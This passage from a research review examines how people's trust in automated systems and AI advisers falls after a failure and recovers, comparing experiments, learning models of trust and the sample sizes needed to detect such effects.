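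The drivers in the swerving car showed no such advantage for late failures, possibly because even the early failure came after half an hour's experience of automated driving. On the second drive, through simulated heavy rain, the car had already drifted towards the lane marking four times. Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, to make the third feel like a fresh start, but drivers may still have had the earlier drives in mind. Participants who met an early error in the legal cases had much less experience to weigh against it.

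Fading can also create an apparent effect of timing. Ebinger and colleagues describe two older experiments that reached opposite conclusions. In one, people filled in a questionnaire after the session and trusted the system less if it had failed late. In the other, researchers added up the changes in trust that people reported during the session, and early failures looked worse. Both results could arise even if people reacted the same way to early and late failures. A late failure is still recent when people fill in the questionnaire. An early failure has more time to lower the total, because the session ends before the late group has given all of its low ratings.

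A student project, summarised in an undated abstract from the Berlin University Alliance, fits the first half of that explanation. Scores on a trust questionnaire were higher when an AI's error came early than when it came late, but weight of advice did not differ. The students wondered whether most participants had noticed the errors, so the behavioural result may mean little. A fair comparison of early and late failures should measure both groups at the same lags after the failure and include enough trials after the late failure for trust to recover.

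### Twenty answers from a language model

The best-spaced ratings come from an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, reported in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025). Sixty-eight people saw a large language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After every answer, participants rated how much they trusted the model and how reliable that answer was.

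Trust dropped immediately and then returned along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more and more slowly after that. On such a curve, each doubling of the lag restores the same amount of trust. Suppose trust is 16 points down at lag 1 and regains 4 points with each doubling:

| Lag | Logarithmic recovery | Exponential recovery with a half-life of three trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | −16 |
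| 2 | −12 | −12.7 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 |
| 8 | −4 | −3.2 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a single half-life can mislead. On the exponential curve, the remaining loss halves every three trials. On the logarithmic curve, the first halving takes three trials and the second takes four. The logarithmic curve then reaches zero and would keep rising forever, so it can only describe a limited stretch of trials. An analyst who reports a half-life should therefore also report how much of the effect was left at a few fixed lags, such as 5, 10 and 15 trials.

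The two curves never differ by more than a point in this example, and ordinary variation in trust ratings would hide a gap that small in a small study. A good fit to a logarithmic curve is therefore weak evidence against an exponential one unless the analyst has compared the two directly.

Trust recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, but the two questions were about different things. The reliability question was about a single answer, so a participant could rate a correct answer on trial 4 as reliable despite the model's mistake on trial 3. The trust question was about the model itself, so participants had to take the earlier mistake into account. The gap therefore does not show that trust recovers more slowly than the model's perceived reliability. To test that, the experimenter would have to ask participants how likely the next answer is to be correct.

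Some participants said that they still distrusted the model after its later correct answers, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage. The ratings do not show that the damage is permanent, because people saw only 17 answers after the error and their trust was still recovering along the fitted curve. They had also seen only two correct answers before it, so the baseline is shaky. Even someone who judged the model only by its record would have needed time to regain trust, since its success rate was 67 per cent after trial 3 and did not reach 90 per cent until trial 10.

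### A gripper that stops too soon

In the experiments so far, users mostly watched a system fail, but with a wearable robot they can finish the job themselves. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025) gave nine people a motorised gripper to wear on one arm. The participants used voice commands to pick up foam blocks with it, and could also close it by bending the wrist. They did not know that a researcher standing nearby was controlling the motor with buttons.

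Each person did 27 grasps with a reliable gripper, then 27 in which it stopped closing too soon 12 times, then 27 more with a reliable gripper. They noticed the incomplete grasps and finished them by hand, so they hardly ever dropped a block. Trust still fell (p = .003), then returned to its earlier level. People lost trust even though they avoided any harm from the errors, which agrees with the results from the memory aid.

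The speed of recovery is unclear because participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire only after every nine grasps, and the analysis averages the three questionnaires from each phase. Trust could have returned after two good grasps or after 20. The questionnaire also asked people to consider everything since the start of the study. If they had followed that instruction, the 12 errors would still have lowered their final ratings. The return to baseline suggests that they were mostly thinking about how the gripper was working at the time.

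Behaviour recovered less evenly. People stopped moving their wrists to help the robot as soon as the errors ended, and the total force they applied returned to normal. But they continued to push harder in the first moments after the gripper stopped closing (p = .048). This could be lasting caution, with users getting ready to step in, or it could be practice, since by then people were completing the task faster and found it less demanding. Because the study had only nine people, a fixed order of phases and about a dozen measures, the result justifies little more than another look at fast physical reactions.

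The participants may also have blamed themselves for some errors. Some spoke louder or leaned closer to the microphone when the gripper failed, as though the robot had misheard them. Users should lose less trust in the robot when they blame their own voice for a failure, so trust might recover less easily when the machine is plainly at fault.

### When the system improves and trust does not

Trust can also fail to rise when a system's performance improves. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports the Dalhousie University experiment in which trust in an automated aid fell over 300 trials while the aid improved. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for just over a second and judged which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. The aid recommended an answer, and participants rated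 their trust in it every ten trials.

In one experiment, 53 people used an aid that started at chance, with 50 per cent accuracy, and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was always right. Their trust declined steadily, but their answers became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that they were still taking some of its advice. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, and their trust rose before levelling off.

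The evidence that a system has to start above some threshold to ever win people's trust is limited. The researchers recruited the second group later instead of assigning people to the two starting levels at random. In the first 50 trials, that group also trusted its aid less than the first group had trusted a worse one, which a threshold does not explain.

Participants in both experiments got no feedback on whether the aid had been right, and the pattern was too hard to make out for them to judge reliably. They therefore couldn't see most of the later passes. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the experiments took place, thinks this contributed to the decline.

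In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the task with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. The aid's reliability again rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Trust stayed roughly level in both groups, and it was higher throughout among people whose aid had started out reliable. Feedback may have stopped the decline, but it did not make trust rise with reliability. The two experiments also used different participants and showed the advice at different points in the trial, so feedback may not be the reason for the contrast.

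In a third version, people behaved as though they had noticed the change, but their average trust ratings hardly moved, whether the aid improved or deteriorated. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 participants in two-step trials without feedback. The group whose aid improved tended to switch to its answer more often as it did so, while the group whose aid deteriorated tended to switch less often (p < .001 for the difference between the groups).

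That does not necessarily mean they had learned how good the aid was. When an aid is right more often, more of its disagreements with the user happen on trials where the user is wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose users working alone are right 75 per cent of the time. When the aid disagrees with them, they switch on half of the trials where they are wrong and a quarter of those where they are right. They would switch on 31 per cent of disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and on 50 per cent with a perfect aid. Reliance would rise even though nobody's view of the aid had changed. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often users switch at the same level of confidence in their first answer.

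The experiments in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) are closer to a test of temporary failure, because the system got worse and then better again. In the laboratory and online, 131 people sorted geometric shapes or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. A simulated AI advised them. Its advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for the first 72 trials, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in successive blocks of 24 trials, and 90 per cent again for the last 72.

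Trust fell and distrust rose during the phase of bad advice, and neither clearly returned to its earlier level afterwards. The paper's abstract reports that trust increased after the advice worsened, but the results, discussion and conclusion all report a decrease, so the results are the better source to cite.

Participants' accuracy did return to its earlier level. This contrasts with trust less than it seems to, because accuracy would fall and recover with the quality of the advice even if people followed it at a constant rate. People's own reports of how much they used the advice also returned to their initial level, which is stronger evidence that reliance recovered.

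Trust may again have failed to recover because participants could not easily see that the advice had improved. The paper describes feedback only for the practice trials, so they probably had to judge the advice from the pictures. They rated their trust only after every second block and at the end, and by the first rating after the improvement they had seen 48 pieces of mostly good advice. The ratings therefore rule out a quick return to normal in this setting, but they don't show how trust changed in the first few trials.

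All of these studies changed reliability over dozens of trials, so they show how trust follows a lasting change rather than how the effect of one failure fades. They are still relevant to short-lived changes because they suggest that good performance restores trust only if users notice it. Even then, results can depend on the cases used. In the study of AI recommendations by Choudhury and colleagues, health professionals' trust declined over one series of 21 fictional patients but stayed fairly stable over the other.

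### Whether a message repaired the trust

Designers often respond to a failure with an apology, an explanation or a confidence score, and then check whether trust goes up. It usually will, because trust tends to recover without any message. The effect of the message is only the extra recovery:

effect of the message at a given lag = mean trust with the message − mean trust without it, at the same lag after the same failure

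A financial-advice experiment shows how recovery caused by an explanation can be confused with recovery that would have happened anyway. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed trust over three rounds, in which people formed an impression of the adviser, met an error, and then had a chance to regain trust. The researchers expected an explanation to repair the damage, and their first draft implied that it had. A reviewer noticed that trust in round 3 seemed to return fully to its original level in all conditions, and pointed out that the explanation might not have mattered. The reviewer also asked for a direct test of round 3 against round 1.

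The same difficulty affects the trivia experiment. Each participant had one of three kinds of help: confidence scores, explanations of what the model could do, or some control and a way to give feedback. Trust recovered equally in all three groups, so the three kinds of help may have worked equally well or not at all. A fourth group that saw the same error without any help would have distinguished these possibilities.

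Timing also matters here. Suppose a failure lowers trust by 2 points at lag 1, and the loss has a half-life of two trials, or one trial with a good explanation.

| Lag | Loss without the explanation | Loss with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the group that received the explanation, trust recovers by 1.5 points by lag 3, but 1.0 of those points would have returned anyway. An experimenter without a control group might credit the explanation with all 1.5. An experimenter who had a control group but waited until lag 9 to measure trust would wrongly dismiss an explanation that had doubled the speed of recovery. A study with only one rating after the repair cannot measure how fast trust recovers.

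The control group should also see a message that interrupts the task, because a break of a few seconds may calm users whatever the wording. A neutral notice of the same length, such as a reminder of how many trials remain, would control for this. Adding a group with no notice would show whether the interruption itself has an effect.

### Carrying over to the next task

A local effect might fade within one task and still affect the next. The best evidence comes from the February 2026 delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which covered 7,200 trials across three kinds of task. Participants whose estimate of the AI's reliability was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If a failure on the last trial of a task had lowered the estimate by 10 points, we might therefore expect about a third of that loss to carry over to the next task.

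That prediction assumes that the first estimate influenced the second. People who think well of AI in general would give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if nothing carried over between them. A direct test would randomly make the final trial of the first task a failure or a pass, then ask for an estimate before the second task began. The experimenter could also tell half the participants that the second task used a different system. If those participants still trusted the second system less after a failure, they would have lost trust in AI systems generally, not just in the one that failed.

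The table below compares the main studies. Those in which trust recovered fully or quickly mostly involved a brief fault followed by a return to normal. Those in which it did not mostly involved long periods of poor advice, often with no feedback to show that the advice had improved.

| Study | Event | Measure | Time observed afterwards | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | Two swerves by an automated car | One-item trust rating; eye tracking | About 11 minutes in the early-failure group | Trust and monitoring returned to starting levels; no failure-free drive for comparison |
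| Two simulator experiments from 2020 | Car malfunctions and stops safely | Trust questionnaire | Three or four further manoeuvres | Most of the effect gone after one manoeuvre |
| Kahr and colleagues | Early or late errors in legal advice | Trust rating; reliance | Rest of a 14-case session | Trust recovered rapidly; reliance recovered too |
| Martell and colleagues | One wrong trivia answer | Trust and answer reliability, rated every trial | 17 trials | Fast at first, then slower; trust lagged behind answer ratings |
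| Chang and colleagues | 12 incomplete grasps in 27 | Trust questionnaire; force and movement | 27 grasps | Trust and most behaviour returned; initial force stayed higher |
| Han and Ko | Error in financial advice | Trust over three rounds | One round | Apparently full in all conditions, according to a reviewer of the first draft |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Aid improves from 50% to 100%, no feedback | Trust rating every ten trials | 300 trials | None; trust kept falling |
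| Holland and Neyedli | Aid improves from 50% to 100%, with feedback | Trust rating every ten trials | 300 trials | None; trust stayed level |
| *Interacting with fallible AI* | 72 trials of worsening advice | Trust and distrust ratings; accuracy | 72 trials | Accuracy and reported use returned; trust did not |

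## Learning models that explain the fading

Most accounts of trust predict that it falls after a failure and returns once the system works again, but they rarely predict how long the return takes. Ebinger and colleagues point out this gap in the feedback loop that researchers usually cite. Learning models can fill it because each has a rule for how much one outcome changes a person's estimate and how much of that change remains after later outcomes. Most of these models describe perceived reliability, but researchers have also fitted them to trust ratings and to reliance.

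### Forgetting a failure or diluting it

The simplest learning model is the delta rule. After each trial, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

After each outcome, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the user moves their estimate of the system's reliability toward that score. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the score that this revision closes. Suppose a user's estimate is 0.90 and their learning rate is 0.2. A failure lowers the estimate to 0.90 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.72. Three passes then raise it to 0.776, 0.821 and 0.857.

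The local effect is the gap between these values and the ones the user would have reached if the system had passed. A pass would have raised the estimate to 0.92, so the gap starts at 0.20. On the next trial the outcome is the same in both cases and cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, which leaves:

new gap = (1 − learning rate) × old gap

The gap therefore shrinks by a fifth on every trial and has a half-life of about 3.1 trials. It would shrink just as fast if the system kept failing, because both estimates would fall and move closer together. The estimate recovers only if the user sees passes. Five passes bring it back above 0.90, but about a third of the gap remains.

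A Bayesian learner updates beliefs by the rules of probability. If the learner assumes that the system's reliability never changes, we can describe their belief about it with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a ÷ (a + b). The learner adds 1 to a after each pass and 1 to b after each failure. A belief of Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.90. One failure changes it to Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 9/11, or 0.818, while a pass would have given a mean of 10/11, or 0.909. The gap between these two means is 1/11, and it shrinks to 1/12 after one further pass and 1/13 after two.

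| Lag | Delta rule after a failure | Delta rule after a pass | Gap | Bayesian after a failure | Bayesian after a pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.920 | 0.200 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.936 | 0.160 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.949 | 0.128 | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.959 | 0.102 | 0.857 | 0.929 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.021 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

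Under the delta rule, each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier outcomes by a fixed proportion. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2 in the estimate, and an outcome from 20 trials earlier has a weight of about 0.002. The Bayesian learner gives both outcomes the same weight, so the effect of an old failure fades only because the record gets longer.

An experimenter could distinguish the delta rule from the Bayesian learner by comparing early and late failures. Under the delta rule, the effect of a failure has the same half-life at any point in the session, but for the Bayesian learner the half-life grows with experience. Starting from Beta(9, 1), the gap left by a failure takes 11 further trials to halve, but starting from Beta(90, 10) it takes 101. For the Bayesian learner, a late failure should therefore lower trust less than an early one, but the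 drop should take longer to halve.

A delta rule with one learning rate also predicts that the people who react most to a failure recover fastest. At a rate of 0.5, the same failure would lower the estimate by 0.45 instead of 0.18, but the half-life of the drop would be one trial. This prediction no longer holds if people learn at different rates from passes and failures. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between linear equations so that trust can respond unequally to good and bad performance. With a rate of 0.2 after failures and 0.05 after passes, a failure still lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.72, but three passes raise it only to 0.76, and the half-life is over 13 trials.

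### Three experiments with a vessel classifier

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough comparison of such rules. It reanalyses three experiments by largely the same team, one from *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2023) and two from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022).

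Participants watched a map of the sea and sorted vessels into six types using a set of rules. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer and whether they and the aid had been right. On the same screen, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct, so the experiments recorded perceived reliability at lag 0 after every outcome.

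The aid's accuracy changed without warning:

- In the first experiment, it was 90 per cent for one group and 60 per cent for another over 40 vessels, then 75 per cent for both over the next 80.
- In the second, it switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels. One group started at the high level and another at the low level, while a third group had an aid that stayed at 75 per cent for all 160 vessels.
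- In the third, it was 90 per cent for 40 vessels, dropped to 30, 50 or 70 per cent for the next 40, depending on the group, and returned to 90 per cent for the last 80. Participants in this experiment knew that the aid had been right 90 per cent of the time in the past.

Strickland and colleagues studied 260 students but excluded 20 who seemed not to be making real judgements, for example because they left the slider at its starting position more than half the time. The researchers fitted eight models separately to each of the remaining 240.

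| Model | How the person forms an estimate | What happens to the influence of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Static Bayesian | Counts all passes and failures equally | Dilutes as the record grows |
| One-speed delta rule | Moves a fixed share of the way towards each outcome | Shrinks by the same share with each outcome |
| Two-speed delta rule | Keeps a slow and a fast estimate, and reports the fast one only when they are far apart | Can be large and brief, with a small remainder that lasts |
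| Sampling one memory | Recalls a single past outcome, more often a recent one | All or nothing on any trial, and rarer as time passes |
| Sampling the latest outcome or the average | Uses either the last outcome or the average of all of them | Strong once, then part of the average |
| Contingent sampling | Recalls what happened after similar recent sequences | Depends on what followed earlier failures |
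| Threshold revision | Keeps the estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then recalculates from recent outcomes | Usually none, occasionally a lasting step |
| No learning | Always gives about the same estimate | None |

The two-speed delta rule had the best score for fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, it came second to sampling one memory, but only because one participant answered unusually.

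A single learning rate could not fit the judgements well, because they jumped after each outcome but also followed the aid's accuracy slowly over dozens of vessels. A rate low enough to produce the slow movement made the jumps too small, and one high enough to produce the jumps spoiled the fit to the slow movement. In the two-speed model, the average slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the group, which gives a half-life of about 17 to 69 trials. The average fast rate was between 0.11 and 0.44, which gives a half-life of about one to six trials.

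We can work through a local effect using the averages from the group whose aid stayed at 75 per cent: a slow rate of 0.01, a fast rate of 0.44 and a switch to the fast estimate when the two estimates differ by more than 0.31. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90. A failure lowers the slow one to 0.89 and the fast one to 0.50. The gap now exceeds 0.31, so the person reports 0.50. After one pass, the fast estimate is back at 0.72, close enough to the slow one for the person to report 0.89. Reported reliability has dropped by 40 points and returned almost completely on the next trial. The remaining point will take about 69 trials to halve, so a single half-life would not describe both the fast and slow parts of the recovery.

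Small changes to these numbers can remove the drop. With the averages from the group that began at 90 per cent, one failure leaves the two estimates 0.29 apart, just under that group's threshold of 0.31, and the person reports 0.87. The reported estimate falls to 0.38 only after a second failure in a row. Few people will match the averages exactly, but if most participants in an experiment ignore a failure and a few overreact to it, they may still all be learning in the same way.

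The slow estimate may also explain why some losses of trust last. Hutchinson and colleagues reported that a period of low reliability had lasting negative effects on perceived reliability, even after the aid improved. With a slow rate of 0.02, a person's slow estimate would fall on average from 90 to 68 per cent over 40 trials with an aid that is right half the time. Forty trials at 90 per cent accuracy would then raise it to 80 per cent, and another 40 to 86. A single failure among many passes would barely change it.

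The static Bayesian model did badly, even for the group whose aid never changed, because it cannot produce a large jump after the latest outcome once the person has seen many others. Contingent sampling did even worse, because the experimenters had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block. In the third experiment's 90 per cent phases, for example, the aid made exactly one mistake in every ten vessels, so after a mistake every remaining recommendation in the block was certain to be correct. Someone who had learned this pattern would have raised their estimate after a failure, but participants lowered theirs.

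### How people differed

For 83 per cent of the participants, one model was clearly the best, though which model it was varied from person to person. Among these participants, the two delta rules together were best for 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the group. The two kinds of memory sampling that favour recent outcomes were best for up to 43 per cent, threshold revision for up to 37 per cent, and the static Bayesian model for at most 9 per cent. In the group with the smallest drop in accuracy, 47 per cent showed no sign of learning.

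Threshold revision resembles the pattern Biswas and colleagues found, in which about two-thirds of estimates did not change after feedback. However, the response scale can affect how often people appear to update. Strickland and colleagues note that in the study that introduced the threshold model, the slider stayed at the participant's last answer, so leaving it alone took no effort. In the vessel experiments, the slider reset to 50 per cent each time, which removes the incentive to leave it alone but may pull answers towards the middle. Experimenters who want to count unchanged estimates should report where the slider started.

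Learning rates also depend on the system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which of two colours had more dots. The AI stated its confidence, and participants learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group, but it was overconfident in one group and underconfident in another.

Li and Steyvers fitted a version of the delta rule in which people learn how far to trust the AI in general and how much weight to give its stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for general trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. People learned more from whichever outcome revealed the error in the AI's confidence, so a failure may have a smaller effect when the AI has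 been underconfident.

These rates are not comparable with those from the vessel task, because Li and Steyvers applied them to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong. In their model, a rate of 0.46 lowers an estimate of 50 per cent to about 44 per cent after one failure when the AI states 50 per cent confidence. In the ordinary delta rule, the same rate would lower the estimate to 27 per cent. Comparing learning rates between papers therefore requires checking which scale they apply to.

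### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Another way to describe individual differences is to group people by how their trust ratings change over time. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) did this for 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. They had help from an automated detector that was right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

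The model is a Beta distribution that adds one amount to a after a pass and another to b after a failure, rather than adding 1 each time. Both amounts differ between people, and for most people a failure added more than a pass. Trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability and on these two amounts, which doesn't happen in models that change trust itself by a fixed amount after each outcome. For example, if a failure counts twice as much as a pass, trust in a system that is right 80 per cent of the time settles at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or 67 per cent.

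Guo and Yang found three types of user: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust changed roughly as the model predicted; oscillators, whose trust ratings swung widely; and disbelievers, whose ratings stayed very low. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same three types in a task where a robot made a series of connected recommendations.

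The largest of these studies, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), classed 91 of its 130 participants as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. The detector was right on only 62 to 70 per cent of trials, and the mix of types did not differ significantly across that range. Disbelievers checked the pictures for themselves on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for Bayesian decision makers and 54 per cent for oscillators.

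Chung and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions. The largest group, generously named "Bayesian decision makers", consists of people with fairly high trust whom the model fits well. This does not show that they reasoned correctly about the detector.

It also doesn't show how they reacted to individual failures. In the model, the group's average values start at a = 231.93 and b = 128.35, a pass adds 2.21 to a, and a failure adds 1.88 to b. With these values, one failure would lower trust from 64.4 to 64.0 on a 100-point scale, and the effect would take more than 150 trials to halve. A few people with very steady ratings may have inflated these averages. Even so, the model's typical error for this group was 5.7 points, which could hide a temporary four-point drop after a failure, like the one in the memory experiment.

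This may explain why a Beta model did well for Guo and Yang but badly for Strickland and colleagues. Guo and Yang measured how closely the predicted curve followed trust over a whole session. Its typical error was 7.2 points, compared with 10.1 for Lee and Moray's equation, which keeps a fixed share of previous trust and so does not become steadier with experience. They also refitted the Beta model to each person's own ratings every ten trials. A curve that settles down can follow trust well over a whole session while missing most of what happens just after a failure, and the vessel judgements were a much harder test of those moments.

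For a study of local effects, the types matter mainly because they can distort an average. Disbelievers have little room to lower their ratings, so they shrink the average drop. A handful of oscillators can enlarge it, or produce dips that have nothing to do with failures. Experimenters should therefore plot each person's ratings before averaging them. Predicting the types in advance is harder. Chung and Yang's model, which used personality and expectations to predict each person's type, was right 70 per cent of the time, no better than guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everybody in the sample.

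### Sudden changes of state

A hidden Markov model represents a person's trust as one of a few states that the researcher cannot observe. The person may jump to another state after each trial, rather than adjusting their trust by degrees. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted such a model to data from 245 people. Each person made 20 judgements about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. After each trial, they learned whether their own decision had been correct.

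The model has states of low, medium and high trust. The last outcome can move a person to another state, and it can also change their next decision directly. Removing either effect made the model's predictions worse. This suggests that the drop in reliance at lag 1 combines a direct effect, which lasts for one trial, with a change of state, which can last longer.

People in the high state were about 15 percentage points more likely to leave it after following wrong advice than after following correct advice. If they had rejected the advice, its correctness changed that probability by only about one point. A failure thus seems to matter much more to people who acted on the advice. But it is hard to explain why people in the low state were 23 points more likely to move up to the medium state after following wrong advice than after following correct advice. The paper gives no margins of error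 for these figures, so they may be quite imprecise.

The model predicted reliance better than every alternative tested, including a cost-benefit calculation and an equation in which trust changes gradually. However, "trust" is only a label for the model's hidden states, which the researchers named according to how often people in them accepted advice. Nobody in the experiment rated their trust.

The model still helps to interpret recovery curves, because sudden changes in individuals can produce a gradual change in the average. Suppose users are in either a low or a high state. After every pass, 20 per cent of those in the low state move up and 5 per cent of those in the high state move down. If a failure puts an extra 30 per cent of users in the low state, that excess falls to 22.5 per cent after one pass and 16.9 per cent after two. The group recovers smoothly, with a half-life of 2.4 trials,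 even though each person switches all at once. An analyst can check for this pattern by counting how many people have returned to their earlier level at each trial after the failure.

In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people tried to detect deepfakes with advice from an AI, which they received either immediately or after making a first judgement. The advice improved their performance, and its timing made no difference. The modelling indicated that participants' trust in the AI changed during the task, based on how capable they expected it to be, and that this trust influenced how willing they were to agree with it.

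A delta rule would predict this finding. At a learning rate of 0.2, a failure lowers trust by 19 points for someone who expected the AI to be right 95 per cent of the time and by 12 points for someone who expected 60 per cent. But a Bayesian learner's reaction also depends on expectations, so the finding is not evidence for one rule over the other.

### New successes, forgetting and alertness

The effect of a visible failure can fade for at least three reasons. The user may see new successes and raise their estimate of the system's reliability. They may forget the failure or recall it less vividly. Or the failure may have made them more alert for a short time without changing what they believe about the system. For example, a startled user may check the next few answers carefully and then relax, while believing throughout that the system is right nine times in ten.

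The delta rule combines the first two causes in a way that is easy to misread. Old outcomes lose influence in it, but only when new ones arrive. If the user sees no outcomes for an hour, the estimate does not move, and the same is true of the Bayesian learner. Forgetting in the everyday sense needs an extra term that pulls the estimate back towards its usual level on every trial:

new estimate = old estimate + forgetting rate × (usual level − old estimate)

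If the usual level is 0.90 and the forgetting rate is 0.1, an estimate of 0.72 would rise to 0.738 and then 0.754 without new evidence.

Some results suggest that new successes cannot fully explain the fading. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helped with bathing fell when it began making mistakes, but had almost returned to their initial level by the next set of ratings, although the mistakes continued. People may have stopped being surprised or decided that the mistakes were harmless, but the paper does not establish the cause.

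New successes do not always raise trust. In the experiment by Holland and Neyedli, trust did not rise even though the feedback showed the aid improving. Both the delta rule and the Bayesian model predict a clear rise in perceived reliability under those conditions. Either participants did not use the feedback to judge the aid, or their trust depended on something else.

### A proposed test with hidden outcomes

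Trials without feedback would help separate the three causes, because people would see no new successes but would still have time to forget or calm down. None of the experiments described here included this test. Li and Steyvers list decay and missing feedback among the questions their study left open.

The test needs only a small change to the 40-trial sequence. On trial 13, half the participants see a failure and the others do not learn the outcome. On trials 14 to 18 the system is always correct, but only half of each group see this. Everyone sees outcomes again from trial 19. Participants estimate the system's reliability on every trial, and the experimenter also records how often they switch to its answer and how often they check it.

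| Cause of the fading | Estimated reliability while outcomes are hidden | Reliance and checking while outcomes are hidden | After outcomes return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New successes | Stays down | Reliance stays down and checking stays up | Recovery begins |
| Forgetting | Drifts back | Drift back with the estimate | Any remaining effect fades |
| Brief alertness | Hardly falls in the first place | Return to normal within a few trials | No further change |

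Reliance can recover without feedback either because the user forgets or because the user's alertness fades. Experimenters need the reliability estimates to tell these apart, because with reliance alone they could easily mistake a user who has calmed down for one who has forgotten.

The causes may also work together. Suppose the failure lowers the estimate by 18 points, and by trial 18 the remaining effect is 4 points among people who saw the outcomes and 12 among those who did not. The people who saw the outcomes then recovered 14 points, of which 6 would have returned without any new outcomes and 8 depended on them.

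The task has to prevent people from working out the hidden outcomes for themselves. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people adapted to the quality of a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Users may also count the system's agreement with them as a success. The dot task avoids part of this problem because both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could not judge the AI by looking. Recording participants' first answers would show whether the effect fades faster after the system agrees with them.

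The study would need to be fairly large. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.90, the failure lowers the estimate by 18 points compared with a hidden outcome. After five more trials, about 6 points of that drop would remain if people saw the outcomes of those trials, and all 18 would remain if they did not. If estimates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would need about 135 people in each of the four groups to detect that 12-point difference four times in five. Adjusting for each person's estimate on trial 12 would roughly halve that number if the two estimates had a correlation of .7.

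## Why the change may not show in overall trust scores

A visible failure can have a large effect on the next few trials and almost none on the score for the whole session. In an invented example, reliance is 18, 10, 5, 2 and 0 percentage points below its usual level on the five trials after a failure, which adds up to 35 points. Over a session of 40 trials, that lowers average reliance by 35 ÷ 40, or 0.875 points. Four such failures, far enough apart that their effects don't overlap, lower it by 3.5 points.

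### How many people an overall score needs

Whether a study can detect such a small difference depends on how much people's session averages vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. The usual formula for comparing two groups is then:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. For one failure, the study needs 2 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 0.875², or about 4,600 people per group.

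At lag 1, the analyst compares two proportions, 70 and 52 per cent, and each person contributes one yes-or-no answer. The variation now comes from the proportions themselves:

people per group = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.18²

This comes to about 110.

| What the analyst compares | Difference in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 40 trials, one failure | 0.875 | 4,600 |
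| Average over 40 trials, four failures | 3.5 | 290 |
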